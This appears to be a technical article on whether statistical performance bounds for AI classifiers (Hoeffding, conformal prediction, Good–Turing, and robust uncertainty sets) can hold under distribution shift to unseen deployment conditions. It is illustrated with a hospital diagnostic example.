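# Bounding the performance of AI systems in conditions absent from their historical data

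## What a performance bound claims and when past data support it

A performance bound is a limit on how badly an AI system can perform, given with the conditions under which it holds and the level of confidence in it. Hospitals, banks and regulators want such limits before a system handles real cases, and usually their only evidence is the system's record on past data. Statistics has good methods for turning that record into a bound as long as future cases resemble past ones. Often they do not, because the system is moved to a new place or the population changes over time. A common remedy is to guard against a range of possible future conditions and to estimate from past data how wide that range should be. This leaves open whether a range estimated from past data can guarantee anything about conditions absent from those data.

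Suppose a diagnostic classifier (a program that assigns each case to one of several categories) reads a scan and returns a diagnosis. Its developers tested it on 10,000 labelled cases (cases whose correct diagnosis is known), 500 from each of 20 hospitals, and it got 5% of them wrong. A 21st hospital now wants to use it, but only if its error rate there stays under 10%. The figures are invented, but the situation is common.

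### Two distributions and the ways they differ

The historical distribution is the probability distribution that produced the past data. In this example, it reflects the mix of patients, scanners and diagnostic habits at the 20 hospitals during the years of collection. The deployment distribution is the probability distribution of the cases the system receives in use, here the patients of the 21st hospital. Both are distributions over pairs of an input (the scan and any other data the classifier receives) and an outcome (the true diagnosis).

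A loss is a number that expresses how bad one prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. Risk is the expected loss under a given distribution, so with this loss the risk is the long-run error rate. The classifier has one risk under the historical distribution, estimated at 5%, and another under the deployment distribution, to which the 10% limit applies.

Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. In covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose 80% of the historical cases came from outpatient clinics, where the classifier errs on 3%, and 20% came from emergency departments, where it errs on 13%. Its overall error rate is then 5%. If half of the 21st hospital's cases are emergencies, and cases within each group look as they did before, the error rate rises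 to 8% even though the classifier and the diseases are unchanged.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. Suppose 10% of past patients had the disease, and the classifier misses 14% of the sick and raises a false alarm for 4% of the healthy, which again gives an overall error rate of 5%. At a specialist centre where 30% of patients have the disease, the same classifier has an error rate of 7%.

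Conditional shift is a change in how the outcome depends on the input. For example, pathologists at the 21st hospital might define the disease more strictly, so a scan that counts as positive elsewhere counts as negative there. Reweighting the old error rates cannot correct for this, because the rates themselves no longer apply.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If the 20 hospitals treated only adults and the 21st also treats children, scans of children lie outside the historical support, and the record contains no results for them. An environment is a site, period or population within which data were collected under common conditions. Each hospital is one environment, but a hospital that replaced its scanners might reasonably count as two, one before the change and one after.

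An uncertainty set is the collection of possible deployment distributions that someone chooses to guard against, and the worst-case risk is the highest risk in that set. In the emergency example, the set might contain every mix of the two groups in which emergencies make up at most half of the cases. The worst-case risk is then 8%, assuming the two group error rates are exact. The radius is the size of the set, measured as a distance from the historical distribution. In this example it is 30 percentage points, because the share of emergencies can rise from 20% to 50%. If the radius is increased to 50 points, emergencies can reach 70% of cases and the worst-case risk rises to 10%, the hospital's limit.

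### What a complete claim contains

A usable bound has four parts: the quantity it limits, the population it applies to, the confidence with which it holds, and the assumptions behind it. For the classifier, a complete claim might be that, with 95% confidence, it misdiagnoses at most 6.2% of patients from the same distribution as the 10,000 test cases. This assumes that the test cases are independent draws from that distribution and that nobody used them to build or select the classifier.

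Readers can misunderstand each part of the claim separately. The quantity here is the share of wrong diagnoses of any kind, and a classifier can keep that share low while missing most cases of a rare cancer. The confidence level describes the procedure. If the developers repeatedly drew fresh sets of 10,000 cases and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of those bounds would be true. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate at the 21st hospital will stay within the bound. People most often omit the population. The claim then becomes "at most 6.2% error", and a doctor at the 21st hospital will naturally apply that figure to patients it never covered.

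Bounds also differ in how finely they apply. A bound on average error limits the risk over a whole population but doesn't show how errors are distributed within it. A bound on each prediction would limit the chance of error for every individual input, which is what a patient would want. It is much harder to obtain because each scan appears in the data at most once, so the data cannot show how often the system errs on it. A worst-case bound limits the average risk under every distribution in an uncertainty set, so some groups can still face a higher risk than the bound. For example, emergency patients face 13% error under the 8% worst-case bound above.

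### What 10,000 cases establish when nothing shifts

If the deployment distribution equals the historical one, the observed error differs from the true error only because of chance in sampling. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how large that difference is likely to be. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form. For independent variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each confined to a range from aᵢ to bᵢ, the probability that their sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²). The same limit applies to the probability that the sum falls short of its expected value by t or more. This is the direction that matters for safety, because a test sample with fewer errors than expected makes the system look safer than it is.

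For the classifier, each variable is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so every range has length 1 and the sum in the denominator is n, the number of cases. Writing the shortfall as a rate ε = t/n gives

P(true error − observed error ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the accepted chance of being wrong, δ, and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). *COIN* (2025), a paper on question answering with guaranteed error rates, uses the same step. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, ε is 0.0122, so if the observed error is 5%, the true error is at most about 6.2%, with 95% confidence. Asking for 99% confidence raises the bound only to 6.5%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

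Hoeffding's inequality needs no knowledge of how the errors are distributed, but the bound it gives is somewhat loose. For counts of errors, an exact bound can be calculated. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the true error rate at which the probability of seeing 500 errors or fewer in 10,000 cases would be 5%, and here it is about 5.4%. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) includes the general result that the exact upper bound is never larger than Hoeffding's. Langford presented the same calculation to machine-learning researchers in a 2005 tutorial, calling it binomial tail inversion. According to *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021), he offered it as a test bound, which can evaluate a classifier on a test set but cannot be used to train it.

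The choice of method matters more in small samples. Suppose the 21st hospital labelled 500 of its own cases and found 25 errors, again 5%. Hoeffding's inequality would put the upper limit at 10.5%, and the hospital would have to refuse the classifier. The exact calculation would give about 6.9%.

The choice of bound matters most when failures are rare. A system with a true failure rate of p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of no failures in n independent cases. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three. If 300 of the 10,000 cases show a particular tumour and the classifier catches every one, its miss rate for that tumour is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the classifier had made no errors in the 10,000 cases, the rule would bound its overall error rate at 0.03%, compared with 1.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

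*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes statistical tests of whether a system understands a subject, and tries to show that the probability of a "ridiculous" answer is below 0.00052. With Hoeffding's inequality and 95% confidence, this would take about 5.5 million samples even if none of the answers was ridiculous. Fewer than 10,000 samples are enough with the Chernoff bound, a related inequality that is much tighter for probabilities near 0 or 1.

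All of these figures assume that the 10,000 cases are independent, and whether they are depends on the population the claim covers. Independence is a fair approximation for patients of these 20 hospitals but not for hospitals in general, because data from 500 patients who share a scanner and a radiology department provide much less information about hospitals than data from 500 patients at 500 different hospitals would.

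### Split conformal prediction

The methods above take the classifier as it is and bound its error. In conformal prediction, the user instead sets an acceptable error rate, and the method adjusts the output to meet it. The classifier returns a prediction set, a short list of diagnoses, rather than a single diagnosis. The method guarantees a level of coverage, the share of cases in which the list contains the true diagnosis. At 90% coverage, the list omits the true diagnosis in 10% of cases.

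The guarantee requires exchangeability, a somewhat weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Items are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that exchangeable items all have the same distribution but may depend on one another. For example, each card dealt from a shuffled pack changes the odds for the rest, but before the deal, every card is equally likely to appear in any position.

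The split version of the method, in the form that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, goes like this for 90% coverage:

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts. Train the classifier on one part and keep the other, say 999 cases, for calibration.
2. Give every calibration case an error score that is high when the classifier found the true diagnosis unlikely. One minus the probability that it assigned to the true diagnosis will do.
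3. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (999 + 1), which is the 900th. This is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, compute the score that each possible diagnosis would receive if it were the true one, and list every diagnosis whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the 900th score is 0.8, the list contains every diagnosis to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 20%.

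If the new patient and the 999 calibration cases are exchangeable, the new patient's true score, which nobody knows yet, is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks (ties aside). It therefore falls among the lowest 900 with probability 900/1,000. When it does, it is at or below the threshold, and the list contains the true diagnosis. This argument does not depend on the classifier's quality, so a poor classifier gets the same coverage as a good one but produces longer lists.

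When there are too few calibration cases, the lists become useless. With eight cases and a 90% target, the formula calls for the ninth-smallest score, which does not exist. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes, the method then sets the threshold to infinity, so the list contains every possible diagnosis. This amounts to abstention, in which the system gives no usable answer for a case.

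The 90% is also an average over both patients and calibration samples. If nine patients in ten belong to a common type with 95% coverage, the remaining tenth can have coverage of only 45% and the overall figure will still be 90%. If cases are independent, one particular calibration set of 999 will typically give a true coverage between 88% and 92%.

*A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the method to radiotherapy planning, where a model predicts the dose a treatment will deliver. The paper bases the guarantee on exchangeability between the calibration examples and the future case. A hospital therefore needs to know whether its next patient is exchangeable with the patients in the calibration set.

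### Why a random split hides shift

Developers usually form their test or calibration set by randomly dividing the data they have, which guarantees exchangeability. Suppose they shuffle the 10,000 cases and hold back 1,000. Random draws without replacement from a finite set are exchangeable whatever the set contains, even if the hospitals vary wildly or a scanner was replaced halfway through. Each hospital contributes about 50 cases to the held-back part and 450 to the rest, so the two parts differ only by chance. The error on the held-back cases is therefore sound evidence about performance on cases from this dataset.

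Pooled data from 20 hospitals contain no cases from a 21st. In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023), a random split produces the calibration sample, and the assumption of exchangeability transfers the result from that sample to future cases. Shuffling the pooled cases guarantees a random split but does not justify assuming that cases from the 21st hospital are exchangeable with them. It also ignores dates and hospital names, which are the only evidence in the data of how much conditions vary between places and years.

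*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the standard practice of random splitting because it artificially enforces exchangeability and gives "too rosy of a picture" of how valid the predictions will be in future. In the paper's own trials, conformal intervals often fell short of their stated coverage after quite small shifts. The paper also cites work by Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, who built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures and trying to change nothing. Published accuracies still dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet, and error rates rose by 50–100%. A proportional rise would take the diagnostic classifier's error rate from 5% to between 7.5% and 10%, the limit of what the 21st hospital will accept.

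Hoeffding's inequality is no safer here than conformal prediction. Its 6.2% leaves the hospital a margin of 3.8 percentage points, but the calculation doesn't indicate whether moving to a new site will worsen performance by one point or twenty. Some methods keep a guarantee under shift by adding assumptions. Weighted conformal prediction, for example, requires knowing how much more or less frequent each input has become. The other main approach is to specify a set of possible deployment distributions and bound the risk over all of them.

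### Where the worst-case approach came from

That second approach is older than machine learning. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk in 1939, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008). Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gave the general theory, in which a statistician must choose a decision without knowing the true distribution, which is "merely known to be an element of a given class". One way to choose is to compute each available rule's risk under the least favourable member of the class and take the rule with the lowest. Wald showed that the problem can be treated as a two-player zero-sum game. His class of distributions is the ancestor of the uncertainty set. He assumed the class was settled before the analysis starts, and deciding where it should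 come from in practice is still the hard part.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the later history. In 1973 Soyster proposed what is now called robust optimisation. This method describes the unknown quantities in a planning problem by a set of possible values, without assigning them probabilities, and picks the plan that does best under the worst value in the set. Researchers neglected the idea until the late 1990s, when El Ghaoui, Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, Bertsimas, Sim and others revived and extended it. The method's weakness is excessive caution, because it gives a very unlikely value as much weight as a likely one.

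Distributionally robust optimisation makes this less strict by judging each plan by its expected loss under the worst probability distribution in a set. Scarf did this in 1958, in a study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. But very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so a set defined by those two values includes many implausible distributions. In the 2010s, researchers therefore began to use sets containing every distribution within a chosen distance of the one observed in the historical data.

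In the usual justification for such a set, given by Kuhn and colleagues, the radius can shrink to zero as data accumulate, because the observed distribution approaches the true one. This is right when sampling error is the only concern. A million more cases from the same 20 hospitals would bring the radius close to zero without making the 21st hospital any more like them, so a radius meant to cover shift has to be chosen on some other basis.

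Machine learning researchers have mostly used worst-case methods to train models, for instance on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Cauchois and colleagues used them to validate a finished model. They built prediction sets that approximately keep their stated coverage under every distribution within a given radius of the historical one. They also estimated from data how large that radius should be, a step they called well motivated "but still heuristic".

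## Why past data alone cannot bound performance in unseen conditions

A radius estimated from past data remains heuristic however good the statistics are, because a system can perform very differently in two deployments that are equally compatible with its entire record. A small construction shows this.

### Two deployments with the same history

Let region A be the historical support and region B everything outside it, such as scans of children when the 20 hospitals treated only adults. The classifier errs on 5% of cases in A. Suppose that 10% of the patients at the 21st hospital are children and that the classifier does exactly as well on adults there as it did before. Then

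error at the 21st hospital = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × (error on B).

The classifier's overall error rate could be anywhere from 4.5%, if it is right about every child, to 14.5%, if it is wrong about every child. The lower rate is slightly better than its record, but at the higher rate the hospital should have refused it.

No past patient was a child, so the 10,000 past results are equally probable under both possibilities. Any procedure that computes a bound from those results will therefore produce the same bound in both. A bound below 14.5% is false in one of them, while a bound of 14.5% or more is true in both but would lead the hospital to reject a classifier whose real error rate may be 4.5%. More data from the same 20 hospitals would not narrow the gap of ten percentage points between the two possible error rates.

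To stay within its 10% limit, the hospital needs an error rate on children of no more than 55%. Guessing between two diagnoses would meet that requirement, since it is wrong only half the time, but a classifier can do worse than guessing on unfamiliar inputs. One trained on adult X-rays might mistake the growth plates in children's bones for fractures, and it would then misdiagnose nearly every healthy child.

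The calculation so far used a known share of B. If that share is an unknown b, the error rate can be as high as 5% + 95% × b. Without a limit on b, this can reach 100%, which is no useful bound. A limit on b would help even if nothing were known about performance on B. The hospital could tolerate any error rate on B as long as B made up less than about 5.3% of all cases, or about 4% if it uses the cautious figure of 6.2% for the error on A. But b is the share of B at the 21st hospital, and the records of the other 20 do not contain it.

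Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split accuracy in the same way, but count a condition as "blind" if it has fewer than some chosen number of past observations, not only if it has none. This is sensible in practice, because three past cases of a condition provide almost as little information about its error rate as none. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, consider the extreme case, the loss on the single worst input. They note that learning from observations cannot in general minimise this loss without every possible pair of input and outcome.

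### What the deployment inputs add

The 21st hospital could give the developers all its scans without the diagnoses. They could then count the children and would know b. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines when such information is enough to determine a classifier's accuracy. A quantity is identifiable if only one value is compatible with what is known. The paper assumes perfect knowledge of the historical joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and of how often each input occurs in deployment. Even then, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if these facts, together with any assumptions about the shift, leave a single possible relation between input and outcome in deployment.

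If only one relation between inputs and outcome is possible, anyone can calculate a classifier's accuracy from it. Suppose instead that two relations, p and p′, are possible, and that the outcome y is either 0 or 1. Take a classifier that predicts 0 wherever p makes y = 1 more likely than p′ does, and 1 wherever p makes it less likely. It has a higher error rate under p than under p′, so its accuracy has two possible values, and the available information gives no reason to prefer either. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

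Their proof picks a classifier to suit the argument, and for another classifier the differences between p and p′ might cancel out. A quantity that is not identifiable can also have a useful bound. With 10% children, the error rate was between 4.5% and 14.5%, which is tight enough for a hospital with a 15% limit. But that range assumed that nothing had changed for adults. Under conditional shift the classifier may be wrong about adults too, and if nothing restricts that shift, every error rate from 0% to 100% is compatible with the same scans.

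Returning a list of diagnoses instead of one does not avoid the problem. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, construct two deployments that have identical histories and inputs but differ in whether patients in one region have a certain diagnosis. To cover this diagnosis reliably in both deployments, a method must list it for many patients in that region. In the deployment where none of them has it, those entries only make the lists longer. This also holds for methods that use randomness, and more unlabelled scans do not help.

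Labelled cases from the new site help, because the two deployments differ in their labels. Han and colleagues give a procedure that uses such cases to set a separate threshold for each diagnosis. For five diagnoses, with 90% coverage of each and 95% confidence overall, their formula requires at least 51 labelled patients per diagnosis. With fewer, the procedure lists that diagnosis for every patient. The guarantee therefore depends on at least 255 labels from the deployment distribution, not on the historical data alone.

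The alternative is to make an assumption that fixes the relation between input and outcome. Covariate shift is one such assumption, under which the mix of inputs may change but this relation does not. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives the deployment risk under covariate shift even when the past data contain outcomes for only some cases, as when doctors biopsy only the patients they suspect are ill. The calculation multiplies each past loss by how much more or less common that input is in deployment, and corrects for the chance that the case's outcome was recorded.

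This still does not help with the children, because their scans had zero frequency in the past and the multiplier would require dividing by zero. The relation between a child's scan and the true diagnosis may well be stable, but nobody observed it at the 20 hospitals. Garg and colleagues therefore include in their covariate-shift assumption that every deployment input lies within the historical support. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, adopts a similar condition for inputs and outcomes together, that anything with zero probability in the past also has zero probability in deployment, and calls it "a rather strong assumption".

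### The same inputs under covariate shift and label shift

Even for inputs that appear in the historical data, the choice of assumption can change the answer. Suppose the classifier sees only one finding, x, which is 1 if a spot is visible on the scan and 0 if not. The outcome y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. In the past, half of the patients had a spot. The disease was present in 90% of the patients with a spot and 30% of those without one. The classifier predicts y = x, so it was right for 90% of the patients with a spot and 70% of those without one, giving an overall accuracy of 80%.

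At the new hospital, 70% of scans show a spot. Under covariate shift, the disease is still present in 90% of scans with a spot and 30% of those without, so the classifier's accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%, an apparent improvement.

Label shift instead keeps fixed how often spots appear in sick patients and in healthy ones. In the past, these rates were 75% and 12.5%, and 60% of all patients were sick. If a share s of the new hospital's patients are sick, spots appear in 75% × s + 12.5% × (1 − s) of its scans. This equals 70% when s is 92%. The classifier is right about the 75% of sick patients who have a spot and the 87.5% of healthy patients who do not, so its accuracy is 0.92 × 75% + 0.08 × 87.5% = 76%.

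| | Scans with a spot | Sick, among those with a spot | Sick, among those without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| New hospital, covariate shift | 70% | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| New hospital, label shift | 70% | 98.6% | 76.7% | 76% |

The scans and the classifier's predictions are the same in the last two rows, so a hospital with an 80% minimum could not determine from any analysis of the images whether to accept the classifier. Diagnosing 20 patients without a spot would usually show which shift had occurred, because about 6 would be sick under covariate shift and about 15 under label shift. Garg and colleagues prove the same point for a continuous input, using two overlapping bell curves in place of the spot.

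Both kinds of shift can also happen together. Tasche studies this combination as factorizable joint shift, in which the probability of each input-outcome pair is multiplied by one factor that depends on the input and another that depends on the outcome. He notes that the deployment inputs alone do not determine such a shift. In the example, with 70% of scans showing a spot and no limit on the outcome factor, the accuracy could be anything from just above 30% to 84%. Covariate shift gives the highest figure in this range, so a hospital that assumed it without a reason would be choosing the most favourable answer.

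### Estimating the chance of something new

Good–Turing estimation does seem to extract information about unseen conditions from past data. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything that did not appear in a sample, as the share of the sample made up of items that occurred exactly once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

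Suppose the developers sort the 10,000 cases by condition, meaning a combination of scanner model, age band and diagnosis, and find 50 conditions that occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next case shows a new condition is then 50/10,000, or about 0.5%. This is because 50 of the past cases have a condition that appears in none of the other 9,999, and if the next case is exchangeable with the past ones, its condition should be new about as often.

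The estimate of the missing mass has sampling error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error with n cases is at most about 0.617/n whatever the distribution, so the typical error with 10,000 cases is no more than 0.8 percentage points. That is small next to a missing mass of 20% but large next to one of 0.5%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no estimator of the missing mass reliably achieves a small relative error without some assumption about the distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) bounds how much the missing mass itself varies from sample to sample. With 10,000 independent cases, it exceeds its average by 1.7 percentage points or more at most 5% of the time.

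The figure also depends on what counts as a condition. Pal and colleagues sorted motion-sensor recordings from two people by activity and got 14 conditions. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. Each step left more of the data in thinly covered conditions. An even finer division put about 95% of the probability in conditions with fewer than five observations. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Both datasets are so small that a fine enough division would leave almost any condition thinly covered, so the 95% should not be taken as typical. But the definition of a condition affects the figure for any dataset. If the developers treated every scan as its own condition, for example, the Good–Turing estimate would be 100%.

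More seriously, the estimate is valid only if the same process goes on producing cases. Suppose the developers count hospitals as conditions. Each of the 20 hospitals appears 500 times and none appears once, so the estimated chance that the next case comes from a new hospital is zero. The next case comes from the 21st hospital with certainty. (Counting each hospital as one draw gives 20 hospitals seen once in 20 draws, and an estimate of 100%.)

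Good–Turing supplies the missing share b from the construction above only if the deployment distribution equals the historical one. With b at 0.5%, the error rate could then be at most about 5.5%, even if the classifier failed on every new case. But under the same condition, the 6.2% bound from the test data already covers rare and new conditions at the rate at which they turn up.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which can fail in ways nobody listed beforehand. It bounds the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure. Developers can check the bound after every test and stop testing when it is low enough. In trials on records of coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure, bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. The trials drew sessions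 at random from the same dataset that stood in for deployment, so they tested the statistical method but not how it performs when deployment conditions differ from those in testing.

Li and colleagues' method works because every new failure that testers find leaves fewer to be found. The chance of an unseen failure can therefore only fall, so a limit on it that held for earlier draws also holds for later ones. This requires a fixed deployment distribution. The test tasks can come from a different distribution, but only if the developer knows how much more or less frequent each task is in deployment than in testing, and this ratio has a limit. If the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, they write, "the problem would be hopeless", because past draws would carry no information about future ones.

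### Whether the argument asks too much

Some readers will object that every inference from past to future needs an assumption, as David Hume argued in the 18th century. The 6.2% bound needs one too, because no finite record can prove that the next patient comes from the same distribution as the last 10,000. If this lack of proof does not discredit ordinary testing, it is unclear why it should discredit a bound for the 21st hospital.

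Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, state that bounding error under distribution shift is fundamentally impossible without assumptions. They add that anyone who trusts a method because it worked on earlier shifts is implicitly assuming that whatever made it work will hold for future ones. They mention Hume's problem of induction in a footnote but leave it to philosophers.

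The objection is correct, but accepting it means giving up the claim that past data alone can bound performance in unseen conditions. It does show that a bound is not defective merely because it rests on an assumption. The two cases differ greatly, though, in how well the hospital can support the assumption it needs. For patients of the original 20 hospitals, the developers can come close to guaranteeing exchangeability by drawing test cases at random from the same admissions the bound will cover. No way of sampling adults comes close to guaranteeing that they are exchangeable with children. A bound that covers children needs an assumption about how the disease looks in them, supported by medical knowledge or by data on children.

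Another objection is that the construction is too pessimistic. Children's diagnoses are not chosen to make the classifier fail, so a classifier that is right about 95% of adults is unlikely to be wrong about every child. Rosenfeld and Garg turn this into a principle about the labelling rules that roughly agree with the past labels. If every reasonably simple rule among them implies a low error rate in deployment, it is more likely that the error rate is low than that the true rule is very complex.

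There is evidence that real shifts follow patterns, and Garg and colleagues themselves propose a way of estimating accuracy that did well on many benchmark shifts, though its errors were much larger on subpopulations absent from the training data. The objection is therefore strong as a claim about what usually happens, but weaker as a basis for a guarantee, because simple rules can disagree about unseen cases. For example, "any dark line across the bone is a fracture" and "any dark line is a fracture unless it is a growth plate" are both simple rules. They give the same labels for adults, whose growth plates have closed, but opposite labels for many children.

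Loukas and colleagues exclude hostile cases differently. They consider only deployment distributions that spread their probability widely over a known domain, so that none can concentrate on the few inputs where the system fails. They then bound the error under all of these distributions using the average error over the whole domain, with every part weighted equally. But if that average error is 5%, their theorem guarantees an error below 10% only for distributions about as spread out as one that covers 98% of the domain evenly. Patients at a children's hospital would not be spread widely enough if the domain included adults. The developers would also need to know the average error over the whole domain, including the parts missing from the historical data.

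Anyone who makes this second objection therefore concedes that the protection comes from restricting the possible shifts. If that restriction is based on past shifts, it still relies on an assumption of continuity. The hospital no longer assumes that its patients resemble earlier patients, but it assumes that the change from the old hospitals to the new one resembles earlier changes between hospitals. This assumption is more plausible, but far less data supports it, because 10,000 cases from 20 hospitals contain only 20 examples of how a hospital can differ from the rest.

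## Choosing the uncertainty set and computing the worst case

A bound for the 21st hospital therefore starts with a decision about which shifts it will cover. For an uncertainty set U, the worst-case risk is

R(U) = sup E_Q[loss], taken over every distribution Q in U.

Here E_Q[loss] is the expected loss if Q is the deployment distribution, and sup (supremum) is the smallest number that the expected loss doesn't exceed for any Q in U. The hospital's risk is at most R(U) if its real distribution belongs to U, but may exceed R(U) otherwise.

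The shape of the set matters as well as its radius, because some common shapes cannot contain a hospital that treats children, however large the radius. The calculations below treat the classifier's 5% error rate as exact to keep the comparison simple.

### Sets that reweight past cases

One simple uncertainty set contains every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of the historical distribution. Suppose the developers expect the 21st hospital's patients to resemble some subgroup that makes up at least 20% of past cases, but don't know which. The smallest such subgroup has 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, and at worst it includes all 500 errors. The worst-case error rate is 500/2,000, or 25%.

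This figure allows for subgroups that share any property at all, including ones nobody recorded. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, restrict the subgroups to those that recorded variables can pick out. For a subgroup with share s, they compute

R = sup (1/s) × E[h × μ],

where μ is the average loss among cases with the same recorded values, and h, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of those cases that goes into the subgroup. If the only recorded variable is the department, the worst 20% subgroup is the emergency patients, and the worst-case error falls from 25% to 13%. The lower figure depends on an extra assumption, that patients within each department stay the same.

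With many recorded variables, developers must estimate μ with a statistical model, which adds error. Subbaswamy and colleagues give confidence intervals for the worst-case estimate, but its variance grows roughly with 1/s², so the estimate for a 20% subgroup has about 25 times the variance of the estimate for the whole sample. They also warn that the model may smooth over small regions with high loss and therefore underestimate the worst case for small subgroups.

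Another common approach limits how far the frequencies of cases can change overall. Let w be the ratio of a case's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the past. The chi-squared distance is the average of (w − 1)² over the historical distribution. For a system with error rate p and a radius of r, the worst-case error is

p + √(r × p(1 − p)),

as long as r is small enough for every ratio in the worst distribution to stay positive. The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The change in the error rate is the average of (w − 1) × (loss − p), which cannot exceed the square root of r times the variance of the loss, and for 0–1 loss that variance is p(1 − p). With p = 5% and r = 0.1, the worst case is 11.9%. In the distribution that produces it, errors are 2.38 times as common as before and correct diagnoses 0.93 times as common. To keep the worst case at the hospital's limit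 of 10%, the radius must be no more than about 0.053.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead averages the logarithm of w over the deployment distribution. The worst-case error q is the solution above p of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r.

For p = 5% and r = 0.1, q is about 17.3%. A radius of 0.1 therefore has no meaning until the distance is specified.

If the 20 hospitals treated only adults, none of these sets can contain a distribution that includes children, because w would be infinite for a child's scan, and so would the chi-squared and KL distances. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) includes this restriction in its definition of a divergence-based set, which requires anything with zero probability in training to have zero probability in deployment too. Increasing the radius only allows more weight on failures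 that already had some chance of appearing in the past. If the developers centre the set on the recorded data, it contains only reweighted versions of the same 10,000 cases. The 11.9% bound may therefore be correct for every distribution in the set and still be false for a hospital where one patient in ten is a child.

### Sets that can contain unseen inputs

Total variation is the smallest share of cases you would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. The replacements can be any patients, including children. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case replaces 10% of patients, all correctly diagnosed, with patients the classifier misdiagnoses, which raises the error rate from 5% to 15%. The earlier construction with 10% children had a maximum error rate of 14.5%, because the children replaced adults in general, including some the classifier would have misdiagnosed.

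This bound requires neither a limit on w nor a measure of how different two scans are, but it counts every replaced patient as a possible error, so the hospital could accept a radius of at most 5 percentage points. The radius also limits the coverage a prediction set can guarantee. To keep 90% coverage when up to 5% of patients may change arbitrarily, the threshold has to cover 95% of the historical distribution. If up to 10% may change, the threshold has to cover the whole distribution, and the system has to abstain if the scores have no known maximum.

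Wasserstein distance takes account of how far the cases move. It is the smallest total cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving a share of cases costs that share times the distance moved. A ball of this kind can contain unseen inputs, but they must be either few or close to inputs in the historical data. The usual bound is

worst-case risk ≤ historical risk + slope × radius,

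where the slope is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. If the average loss is 0.08, the slope is at most 2 and the radius is 0.03, the worst-case risk is at most 0.14.

This formula doesn't work for error rates, because the slope of 0–1 loss has no limit. The loss can jump from 0 to 1 after a tiny change in the input if that change flips the classifier's answer. Suppose 30% of all cases are correct diagnoses within a distance of 0.1 from a point where the answer flips. Moving them past that point without changing their true diagnoses raises the error rate from 5% to 35%. The new distribution is at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 from the original, so a ball with a radius of 0.03 contains it. If the cases were ten times closer, a radius of 0.003 would be enough. Developers can replace the error with a smoother loss that is never lower than the 0–1 loss, but they then have to justify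 a limit on how fast that loss grows on new inputs.

An uncertainty set defined by distance needs a sensible way to measure it. The number of changed pixels can be a poor measure for medical scans, because a change in brightness alters every pixel and may have no medical meaning, while a hairline fracture alters only a few.

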